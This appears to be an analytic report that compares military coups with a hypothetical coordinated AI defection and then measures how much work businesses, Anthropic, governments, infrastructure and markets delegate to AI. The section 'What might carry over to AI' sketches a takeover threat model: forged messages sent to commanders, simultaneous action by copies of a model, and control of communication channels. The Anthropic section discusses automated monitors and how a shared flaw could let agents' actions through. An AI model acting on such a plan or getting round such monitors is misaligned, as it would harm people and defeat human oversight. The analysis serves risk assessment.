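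Luttwak and Singh disagree less about numbers than this suggests, because Luttwak also thought that a wait-and-see attitude usually helps the plotters. His example is the 1961 revolt by French generals in Algeria. Most of the forces there waited, and one general moved his headquarters to another town to avoid choosing a side, which Luttwak thought favoured the plotters. The revolt still collapsed within days, after President de Gaulle appealed to the soldiers by radio.

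Luttwak also warned that a single loyal formation could defeat a coup. In South Vietnam in 1960, rebels seized the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, but the presidential guard kept them out of the palace. President Diem's staff called for help, and the rebels surrendered after two loyal divisions surrounded them. This fits Luttwak's account well, but it also fits Singh's, because commanders elsewhere had good reason to doubt that Diem had lost while he was free and still giving orders.

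### Who leads the attempt

Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders have a higher rank. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, divided 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 into those by *elite officers*, such as chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, and those by *combat officers*, who have no share in political power. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (about 146 of 191), and combat officers in 29% (about 83 of 286).

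This classification depends on an officer's political position, which may differ from his rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led Egypt's coup of 1952 and still a colonel when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues count the 1952 coup as a combat officers' coup and the 1954 one as an elite coup, because by 1954 Nasser belonged to the junta.

Scholars define coups differently. Powell and Thyne (2011) count attempts by any member of the state's elite, whereas several earlier lists count only attempts by the armed forces. But the totals are similar. Powell and Thyne's list has 235 successes in 475 attempts up to 2017, and Singh's has 238 in 471 up to 2000. In each of the six lists that Albrecht and colleagues compare, 40% to 51% of attempts succeed.

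Singh explains the effect of rank by saying that generals have the contacts and reputation to make a coup look certain to succeed. But generals also command more troops, so the effect could come from superior force, as Sutton (2016) points out in a review also titled *Seizing Power*. Capozza (2026) disputes the force explanation in *When Coups Win*, saying that the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rates. In his mathematical model, a group's influence over the outcome comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra people without these do not increase it.

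Capozza also warns against treating the success rate as a measure of how strong governments are. Plotters risk hanging if they fail, so they wait until their chances justify the risk. A rate near one half then mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which counts 245 successes in 491 attempts, also concludes that plotters choose their moment carefully. If so, the figures are little help in predicting whether an attempt would succeed at a moment nobody had chosen.

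### How many soldiers took part

Some of the small forces in the coups that Davidson and colleagues cite may have been a large share of their country's army, since a small country might have an army in which 150 soldiers are a large part. The ten soldiers in Ghana, however, were well under 1% of an army of thousands.

About 1,000 soldiers arrested the president of the Dominican Republic in 1965. Most of the military stayed passive, and the national police, a counterweight to the army, either joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. The president lost power, but a civil war and an American intervention followed.

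A force of similar size failed in Tokyo in February 1936. Junior officers led more than 1,000 soldiers, less than 1% of the Japanese army, in assassinating political and military leaders and occupying much of the city centre. Orbach writes that the rebels' supporters among the generals were at first better placed than their opponents, and that undecided officers considered joining. Then the emperor ordered his generals to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Because officers regarded him as divine, no influential officer could keep supporting the rebels. By the fourth day the army had turned on them and their own soldiers were deserting.

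Orbach uses this case to dispute Singh's claims that ideology does not matter in a coup and that civilians rarely matter. He adds that Singh's sample leaves out every coup before 1950, and that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

The failed 2016 coup in Turkey is also hard for Singh's theory to explain. A small minority of the armed forces took part. They captured the state broadcaster and CNN Turk and broadcast to the nation, as his theory would recommend. But they did not capture President Erdoğan, who addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the plotters. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can no longer expect to control what everyone hears. Singh has a partial answer, since he holds that the content of the message matters as well as control of the station.

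The share of the army that backed the plotters varies widely among the coups with known numbers. A force well under 1% of the army succeeded in Ghana and failed in Tokyo. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed even though, according to The Strategy Bridge, all the high-level officers supported them. These cases show no share that guarantees success and no minimum below which a coup must fail. Other soldiers' willingness to fight explains the results better than the size of the rebel force.

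### When soldiers refuse to defend a government

Soldiers can also bring down a government without seizing anything. In Petrograd in February 1917, troops who had orders to suppress the crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days, although most of his army was far away at the front. In Iran in February 1979, the commanders declared the armed forces neutral, and the shah's last government fell. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the military broke with President Marcos, and crowds protected the rebels' camps. Another Philippine president, Joseph Estrada, fell in 2001 after army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

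The percentage of a force that defected depends on what counts as defecting. In the Iranian Revolution, far fewer soldiers actively joined the revolutionaries than stopped defending the government. The second group may matter more for predicting whether a government will survive, because a government loses the use of a regiment that stays in its barracks even if the regiment never helps the rebels.

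The best-known statistical study of such uprisings is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared violent and non-violent campaigns since 1900 and found that non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often, and were much more likely to succeed when security forces defected. But they recorded only whether defection happened, so their result doesn't show whether winning over half the police helps more than winning over 5%. Soldiers also tend to abandon governments that already look doomed, so some of the defections may have been a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause of it. Critics have objected that many of the campaigns classed as non-violent included riots or other violence.

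Civilians can also undo a coup after soldiers have carried it out. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), a monograph from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, treats this as one of six ways coups and civil resistance interact, with the Soviet Union in 1991 as an example. Singh thinks street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup that is already succeeding. That may be right if soldiers think everyone else has accepted the new rulers, but a large enough crowd can show them that many people have not.

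### What might carry over to AI

A joint AI defection could benefit from passivity in the same way. If AI systems ran an army's communications, they could send each commander a different forged message saying that the others had already accepted the new leadership, which might convince more people than a radio announcement. Commanders could check by telephone or in person if they had a channel the systems did not control. Most of the army might do nothing while it tried to find out who was giving the orders.

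Human plotters have to recruit one another in secret, and any recruit might betray them. Copies of one model that shared a flaw might not need to recruit. They could also act within the same minute, which would leave a government less time to find loyal troops than the half day or so it has in the average coup, by Luttwak's account.

The difference between elite and combat officers suggests that the authority delegated to AI deserves more attention than the number of machines it controls. An AI that drafts and transmits orders for a general staff is somewhat like a chief of staff, even if it controls no weapons, while an AI that drives supply lorries is closer to a private. If the comparison holds, an army with few autonomous weapons could still have a low threshold, because the systems that pass on its orders could misdirect everyone else. But a chief of staff's subordinates know who he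 is, whereas the AI would have similar authority only while people believed that its orders came from a human commander.

Governments have long tried to protect themselves against their own armies. Quinlivan (1999) examined how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this, and how such *coup-proofing* weakened their armed forces. A common method is to keep a second force outside the normal chain of command. An army that used AI could similarly keep some units with manual equipment and human communications, but it would probably lose efficiency in a similar way.

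### Why a defection against everyone is different

Luttwak compared the state to a machine that carries out orders as long as they come from the right source. A coup uses a small part of the machine to seize the controls of the rest. The next morning, the same clerks collect taxes, the same engineers run the power stations, and the same police direct traffic, because most of them expect their lives to continue much as before. The 10 or 150 soldiers who took the capital did not have to do this work. AI systems that defected against everyone would have to make people keep working for them or automate their work.

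The colonel from the earlier example would also have less reason to join. If life under victorious AI systems is worth 0.5 to him instead of 2, he joins only when he thinks they have more than an 86% chance of winning, up from 60%. If it is worth nothing, he never joins. Capozza finds a similar effect among human plotters. A reputation for savagery helps them up to a point, but "a junta feared enough is a junta not worth joining." He adds that people who expect the winners to purge the losers act before the winners can reach them, rather than staying neutral.

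Soldiers would also be less reluctant to fight defecting AIs than a human coup. When coups are bloodless, it is partly because officers do not want to kill soldiers from their own country, and they would have no such objection to destroying a drone or a server. This applies only once people know that machines are attacking them.

The more of the army resists, the more strength the defectors need, and the higher the threshold. Suppose that they hold 10% of an army's strength. If the rest of the army behaves as in a successful coup, with 5% resisting and 85% waiting, the defectors have twice the strength of their opponents. If instead half of the army fights them, they are outmatched five to one. (These figures are invented.)

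The lists also differ on how long plotters must hold power for a coup to count as successful. Albrecht and colleagues require ten days, and Powell and Thyne require seven. A coup whose plotters lost power after a month would count as a success in both lists, but it would not have been decisive.

Most coups have also happened in countries unlike those automating fastest. More than 90% took place under non-democratic governments, according to LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* Of the 29 coups and attempts after 2010 that the Institute for Advanced Study counted, 22 were in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index. It is unclear whether soldiers in a rich democracy would wait to see who won as readily as the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana.

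Finally, coup plotters have to overcome only one country's forces. Neighbouring governments often leave the new rulers alone, since a change of president next door rarely threatens their own survival. They would have much more reason to intervene against AI systems that had turned on people in general, particularly if those governments used the same models. If a defecting share of 1% or 10% were enough to capture one capital, the defecting systems would still face every foreign army, unless the systems inside those armies defected too.

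## Measured delegation in businesses, government and infrastructure

How much AI systems would control on the first day of a defection depends on how much people have already handed over to them. Most published statistics instead measure how many people or companies use AI, which is easier to measure. A lawyer who has a chatbot summarise a contract and then checks the summary against the text is using AI, while an insurer whose model pays small claims before any clerk sees them has delegated those payments to AI. Both would answer yes in a survey of AI use. If the models turned hostile, the lawyer's could write a misleading summary, but the insurer's could send out money.

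Some machines act without approval but use no AI. For example, a relay that disconnects a faulty power line follows rules that engineers wrote, and nobody approves each disconnection. Such conventional software cannot plan a defection, though an AI could hack into it.

### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the most careful count of AI use. It has no AI to sell, and it designs its sample to represent the whole country. In its survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of businesses reported using AI, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page on the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

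The Census Bureau's question is very broad, though. The bureau asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks, and its examples include voice recognition (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A bakery whose owner has a chatbot draft an advertisement counts the same as a warehouse that lets a model order all its stock.

The share of firms using AI also counts a bakery as much as a company with 50,000 staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but they employed 32% of workers. According to Willison's averages of six successive surveys, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI by early October 2026, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

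The bureau's figures are hard to compare over time because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest businesses said yes in September 2025. About 30% said yes to the broader question by February 2026, but at least part of that rise comes from the change in wording. The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

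Other surveys give quite different percentages. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% of firms with a survey in which 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap exists because large firms employ more people, and some staff may use AI without their employer counting it.

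None of these percentages measures delegation. The closest the Census data come is a question about how AI affects workers' tasks. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of the working paper, reports that two-thirds of the firms that used AI said it mainly augmented tasks, and 2% reported job cuts because of it. The remaining third of the 18% of firms that used AI, or about 6% of all US firms, used it mainly in some other way. This 6% is only a rough indication of the scale of delegation, because only some of these firms will have delegated whole tasks, and some of the firms that mainly augment tasks will have done so too.

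### Firms that run agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as finding a supplier's invoice, checking it against the order and entering it in the accounts. Surveys of agent use therefore come closer to measuring delegation than surveys of AI use in general.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents beyond experiments and pilots in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

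The survey does not show what share of the work agents do or whether a person approves it. The percentages are shares of respondents, who might work for the same company or know little about other departments. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from showing that large companies are moving quickly. However, it also reports that only 37% of respondents attribute any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same as last year. If agents had taken over a large part of the work at big companies, more of those companies would probably have seen it in their profits.

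Agents have spread unevenly within companies. In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents report scaling them in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and only 3% in manufacturing. By this measure, agents are mostly far from controlling physical production. But IT departments hold the passwords and administrator rights for a company's other computer systems. If agents receive some of that access, they could gain a large share of control over a company while doing a small share of its work, as in the essential services that worry Sienicki and Sienicki.

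The difference between using AI and depending on it is clearest among small businesses. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had completed its training programme, and 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). About three-quarters of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Only 18% used agents (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). People who sign up for a bank's business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners, so adoption among small firms overall is likely to be lower.

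### How people use the models

AI companies, unlike survey researchers, can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with the company's Claude models. It calls a conversation *automated* if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, either by giving a plain instruction or by sending back results for correction, and *augmented* if the user collaborates more with the model.

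In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface (which companies use to build Claude into their own software) was automated, compared with about 50% on the Claude.ai website. But by February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly in both kinds of use, according to Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report.

The 77% is a share of one company's traffic, not of business activity. Automated use is also not the same as delegation in the sense used here. A request to translate a document counts as automated even if the user reads every line of the translation before sending it. But a company's software might also pass Claude's answer straight to a customer or a payment system. Anthropic sees only the request, so the true rate of delegation within that 77% could be almost anything.

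In its June report, Anthropic (2026) measured how many decisions users left to the model, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, its tool for programming and other long tasks, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, another of its products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. The gap remained when the same model, Sonnet, handled both. How much people delegate therefore depends partly on the product, and a company could raise delegation across millions of users by changing the default tool.

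The same report bears on whether people keep the skills they would need to recover. Users who delegated most said they were learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and don't rule out skill erosion. In November 2026 it published interviews with 58 customers, including a law firm where AI wrote the first drafts of some documents, so junior lawyers got less practice at writing them. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, the firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. That preserves the ability to judge a contract, but perhaps not to write one without help.

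### Inside an AI company

Anthropic is one of the few organisations that publish a figure for how much of their work AI leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" refers to AL4 on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5, as Campbell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

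Anthropic used AI to rate its work from Slack messages and other internal documents. It acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI's work, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company also has incentives to report either a high figure, which impresses investors and supports its chief executive's argument that the industry should slow down, or a low one, which would reassure regulators.

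A person can supervise a task without approving each step, so the 26% is not enough to determine how much Anthropic delegates. Its monitoring figures are more useful. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system examined the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer.

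People therefore approve very few of the agents' individual actions, and approval is mostly automatic. If the monitor shared a flaw with the agents, it might let through the actions people would most want to stop. This may still be safer than asking people to approve a billion decisions, which they would soon do without reading them.

Another widely quoted figure overstates delegation. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people still reviewed code, and that their reviewing had become the bottleneck. A company could have AI write all of its code and still decide for itself whether to use it, provided that the reviewers actually read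 it. That gets harder as the volume grows, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the average engineer's output at eight times the 2021–2025 level.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents that Anthropic employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If the six hours include this waiting, agents did about 1.2 hours of actual work for each human hour.

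The waiting suggests that many of these agents would soon stall without people. In Cotra's removal test, removing the staff would still set Anthropic back a great deal, but it is harder to tell whether it would do so more than removing Claude would. AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who was summarising a conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the 11-week study that found faster progress at the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement.

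That study is the best outside evidence about any AI company, but it measures how fast the models improve, not how much of the work people have delegated. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. They also report that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

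In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. This is a reason to prefer records of what agents did, such as the monitoring figures, to employees' impressions of how much AI helps them.

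### Government agencies

The Census survey covers businesses, and no government publishes an equivalent for itself. US federal agencies do have to list their uses of AI, and the 2024 list had more than 1,700 entries. Agencies marked more than 200 of these as affecting people's safety or rights. The number of entries is a poor guide to how much authority the systems have, because a chatbot that helps staff write emails and a system that helps decide who gets a benefit each count as one entry.

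Governments delegated decisions to computers well before they used learned models. From 2015 the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with tax records and demanded money back from people who appeared to have earned too much. The software spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work, and officials had largely stopped checking its output. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned the method in late 2019.

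The software did simple arithmetic, and the government could have stopped it at any time with one decision. Stopping it took about four years because officials ignored legal advice and defended the scheme while it appeared to save money. This fits Clarke's point that interested parties and honest doubt can delay a correction for years, even though nothing in the system resisted being turned off.

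AI agents in government could matter out of proportion to their number, since a tax office or a ministry's payment system can freeze bank accounts and withhold salaries. The available evidence supports only the conclusion that governments use AI widely for paperwork and that nobody has measured how often it decides anything alone.

### Electricity, water and telephones

Infrastructure is nearly the opposite, with much automatic control and little AI. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, which people could not do by hand. When a line has a fault, relays disconnect it in a fraction of a second. Control software adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds, and in many markets another program recalculates every five minutes how much each station should produce. Operators in a control room monitor these systems, plan maintenance and take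 over when something unusual happens.

Almost all of this software follows explicit rules or solves equations that engineers chose. Grid companies use learned models mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. A hostile model could leave the grid short of power by producing bad forecasts, but operators would see the error within hours and could fall back on simpler methods.

Automation matters less in an attack if people can still operate the equipment themselves. In December 2015 hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened the switches at dozens of substations, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to close the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attack damaged control equipment, so the companies operated partly by hand for months.

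Water systems are simpler. Small industrial computers, usually following fixed rules, start pumps when a tank runs low and adjust the dose of chlorine. Many pumping stations have no staff on site, but the tanks often hold about a day's supply, which gives people time to find a fault and run the pumps manually if they still have electricity.

Telephone and internet networks have much less slack. Routers choose paths for data and redirect it around failures without human approval, and mobile networks adjust their own signal strength. Basic routing uses conventional algorithms, but learned models help with some of the tuning of mobile networks, for example by predicting when an operator can put a mast into sleep mode to save power.

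In July 2022 a faulty update at the Canadian company Rogers accidentally cut off more than 12 million customers for most of a day. Many of them could not make emergency calls, and card payments failed across the country. Rogers' engineers had trouble getting in to repair the network because the system they used to manage it depended on the routers that had failed. To produce the same lockout, a defecting AI would need to control only the route by which engineers reach the equipment.

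### Ports, data centres and driverless cars

Automated container ports use driverless vehicles and stacking cranes, and software decides where each container goes. People still handle most of the lifts between ship and quay, often from a remote control room. The International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, counted 53 automated terminals in 2021, with about 4% of the world's container capacity. Their control software is mostly conventional. Other ports also use such software for planning, while people drive the machines.

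In data centres, programs continuously start, move and stop other programs, and no operator approves each change. Learned models have also controlled some of the physical equipment. In 2018 Google announced that a model was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, where an earlier version had only made recommendations. Every five minutes the model read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. A conventional control system then checked the settings against limits the operators had set, and the operators could switch the model off and return to ordinary rules.

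That design keeps a learned model from acting outside limits that people chose in advance, even though nobody approves each setting. It works well for cooling because people can write down the safe range of temperatures. Equivalent limits would be harder to write for an agent that manages a company's software.

Automatic updates are also a form of delegation, though few companies think of them that way. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that its customers' computers installed automatically. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The machines failed together because they had the same supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, and some airlines took days to return to normal. Recovery took much longer than removing the cause, as in the invented office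 country whose soldiers reached the data centres on the second day.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of learned models controlling physical machines in public. No person approves each turn or stop, although remote staff can advise a car that requests help. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars still relied on this help. When the traffic lights went dark, cars from Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American service, sent so many requests for confirmation that staff could not keep up. Some cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service.

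### Counting the machines

Driverless fleets are small. A software recall that Waymo filed in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, or about one in 90,000 registered vehicles in the United States. The Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide each had around a thousand robotaxis at about that time. All of these fleets have probably grown since, but even ten times as many vehicles would be a tiny fraction of road transport. Software could move many more cars than these, because millions of privately owned cars can steer and brake themselves under a driver's supervision and receive updates over the internet. People have not delegated driving to those cars, but an AI system that controlled the updates might be able to take over the driving.

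Industrial robots are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million in the world's factories at the end of 2024 in its report *World Robotics 2025*. Factories installed 542,000 that year, more than half in China. The federation, a trade body with an interest in showing a growing market, counts any sufficiently flexible programmable arm, whether or not it uses AI.

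Most of these robots are bolted to the floor and repeat movements that a technician programmed. Their combined physical capacity is large, but hardly any of it is delegated to AI. A defecting system that took over a car factory could stop production or damage the machines, but to make anything useful, it would need people to deliver steel, replace worn tools and clear jams. Robots could eventually help AI systems do without those people, but the number of robot arms does not measure how close that is.

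### The sectors side by side

The table compares these sectors. It leaves out financial trading, where programs already place most orders, and military forces, which have delegated some targeting to machines. "Share of work" means the share that AI does, excluding conventional software.

| Sector | Share of work | Degree of autonomy | Who can stop it | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
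| US businesses overall | Unknown; 24.6% of firms use AI somewhere | Mostly assistance | Managers and staff | Good for use, poor for delegation |
| Large companies with agents | Unknown; 40% of respondents report scaling them | Several steps without help; approvals unmeasured | IT staff, or the model's supplier | One consultancy's online survey |
| AI research at Anthropic | AI leads 26% of rated work | High; people see few individual actions | Anthropic's engineers | The company's own ratings, made with AI |
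| Government agencies | Unknown | Mostly assistance, with some automatic decisions | Ministers, officials and courts | Lists of projects and single cases |
| Electricity | Small, mainly forecasting | High, under fixed rules | Control rooms and field crews | Good on how control works; no count of learned controllers |
| Water | Close to none | High, under fixed rules | Local operators, by hand | As for electricity |
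| Telecommunications | Small, mainly tuning | High, mostly under fixed rules | Engineers, if they can still get in | As for electricity |
| Container ports | Unknown; automated terminals had about 4% of capacity in 2021 | High for moving and stacking, lower at the ship | Terminal operators | One count, now old |
| Data centres | Unknown | High for software; learned cooling control at some sites | Operators and anyone who can cut the power | Company announcements |
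| Driverless taxis | Waymo had about 0.001% of US vehicles in December 2025 | High, with remote help | The company's staff | A regulatory filing |
| Factories | Unknown; 4.66 million robots, mostly without AI | High, but repetitive | Workers at the machine | A trade body's count |

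## Algorithmic trading, where machines already place most orders

Financial trading comes closer to total delegation than any other large function. In the biggest share and futures markets, programs set the timing, price and size of most orders without a person approving each one. Many of these programs follow fixed rules and have little in common with the AI agents companies are now adopting. But they have caused several large failures, and the markets recovered from each. Trading is therefore a partial test of whether a failure becomes irreversible once machines do most of the work.

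### How much of trading is automated

European Union law counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". This includes trades in which a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares and a program splits the order into thousands of small purchases. Published figures on algorithmic trading therefore measure how orders reach the market, and are a poor guide to who decides what to own.

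Algorithms account for about 60–73% of US share trading by volume, 40–50% of European share trading and more than 70% of futures trading, according to The TRADE's *Beyond the Data*. The magazine credits JP Morgan and Bloomberg estimates in a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, but that survey covers currencies and privately traded derivatives, so it is unclear where the share-trading figures came from. In India, Business Standard's *Trading with machine* concludes from National Stock Exchange data that machines now dominate every segment.

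Currencies are harder to measure. Traders exchange about $9.5 trillion of them a day (Johnson 2026, *Algos Are 'Dominating' Buy-Side Currency Trading, Report Says*). In 2020 a BIS committee estimated that programs that carry out investors' orders handled 10–20% of spot currency trading. This excludes the programs dealers use to set their own prices, so the automated share by the EU definition must be higher. For government bonds, a 2015 US official report found that firms trading automatically for themselves accounted for more than half of the volume on the electronic platforms where dealers trade the newest Treasury bonds. That figure excludes dealers' trades with their own customers, many of which are negotiated by message or telephone.

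People still choose the strategies, decide how much money to risk, set the limits and switch programs off. Some traders use algorithms very little, and one told The TRADE that their desk might send only a handful of trades a week through them.

### August 2007: similar portfolios, sold together

In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares by statistical rules lost heavily, although US share indexes rose on the first three days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT could not see the funds' portfolios, so they simulated a typical strategy on historical prices. They think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender wanted its money back. They traced the main wave of selling to Monday, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m.

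These funds bought shares that their rules rated cheap and bet against shares that the rules rated expensive. Many used similar rules, so the sale lowered the prices of shares the other funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Their losses forced some of them to sell too.

The simulated strategy lost 1.2% on Tuesday, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. Real funds magnified such returns with borrowed money. A fund with four dollars of purchases and four dollars of opposing bets for each dollar of its own would have lost about 25% by Thursday night. Its loss would have shrunk to about 7% by Friday night if it kept its positions, but not if its lenders made it sell on Thursday.

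No exchange halted trading or cancelled these trades, because nothing had malfunctioned. Each program was doing what its owner wanted, and the funds had not agreed to act together. The selling stopped when the funds that had to sell had finished, and the following Monday Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into one of Goldman's damaged funds.

### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already falling, the asset manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the firm was selling them to hedge shares it held. According to the official report, quoted in an LSE post, the program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If other traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the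 program would try to sell about 1,800 in the next, so it sold faster when trading was heavier.

The E-Mini then fell 5% in four and a half minutes, and a fund that tracks the same index fell 6%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy that fund had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level. High-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed little of the selling. In the last 14 seconds before the trading pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

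Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. All the investors selling to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 more than they bought, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them (IFM, 2011). Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised. The US regulators for shares and futures dated the rebound from this pause (SEC and CFTC, 2010).

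Individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading, which left few buyers. Some orders then matched *stub quotes*, placeholder offers not meant to be used, at absurd prices such as a cent a share. About 300 securities traded at such prices, according to Daly's *The Telltale Trade*. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades more than 60% away from the earlier price, so sales at half the earlier price stood.

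The cause of the 2010 flash crash is still in dispute. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, concludes that high-frequency traders did not set it off and that longer-term buyers ended it. The official report found no manipulation, but in 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to misleading the futures market with orders he planned to cancel, including on the day of the crash. It is unclear how much he contributed. Prices recovered within the hour, but regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation.

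### 1 August 2012: Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a program went wrong at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading. From 27 July 2012, technicians installed new code on the servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but one technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a colleague to check. The missed server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

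Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server received orders with the reused setting and started Power Peg. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once an order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending buy and sell orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled.

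Senior staff saw the positions build up at the opening but could not tell where they came from. Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could block an order. In one attempted fix, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so the old function began running on those too.

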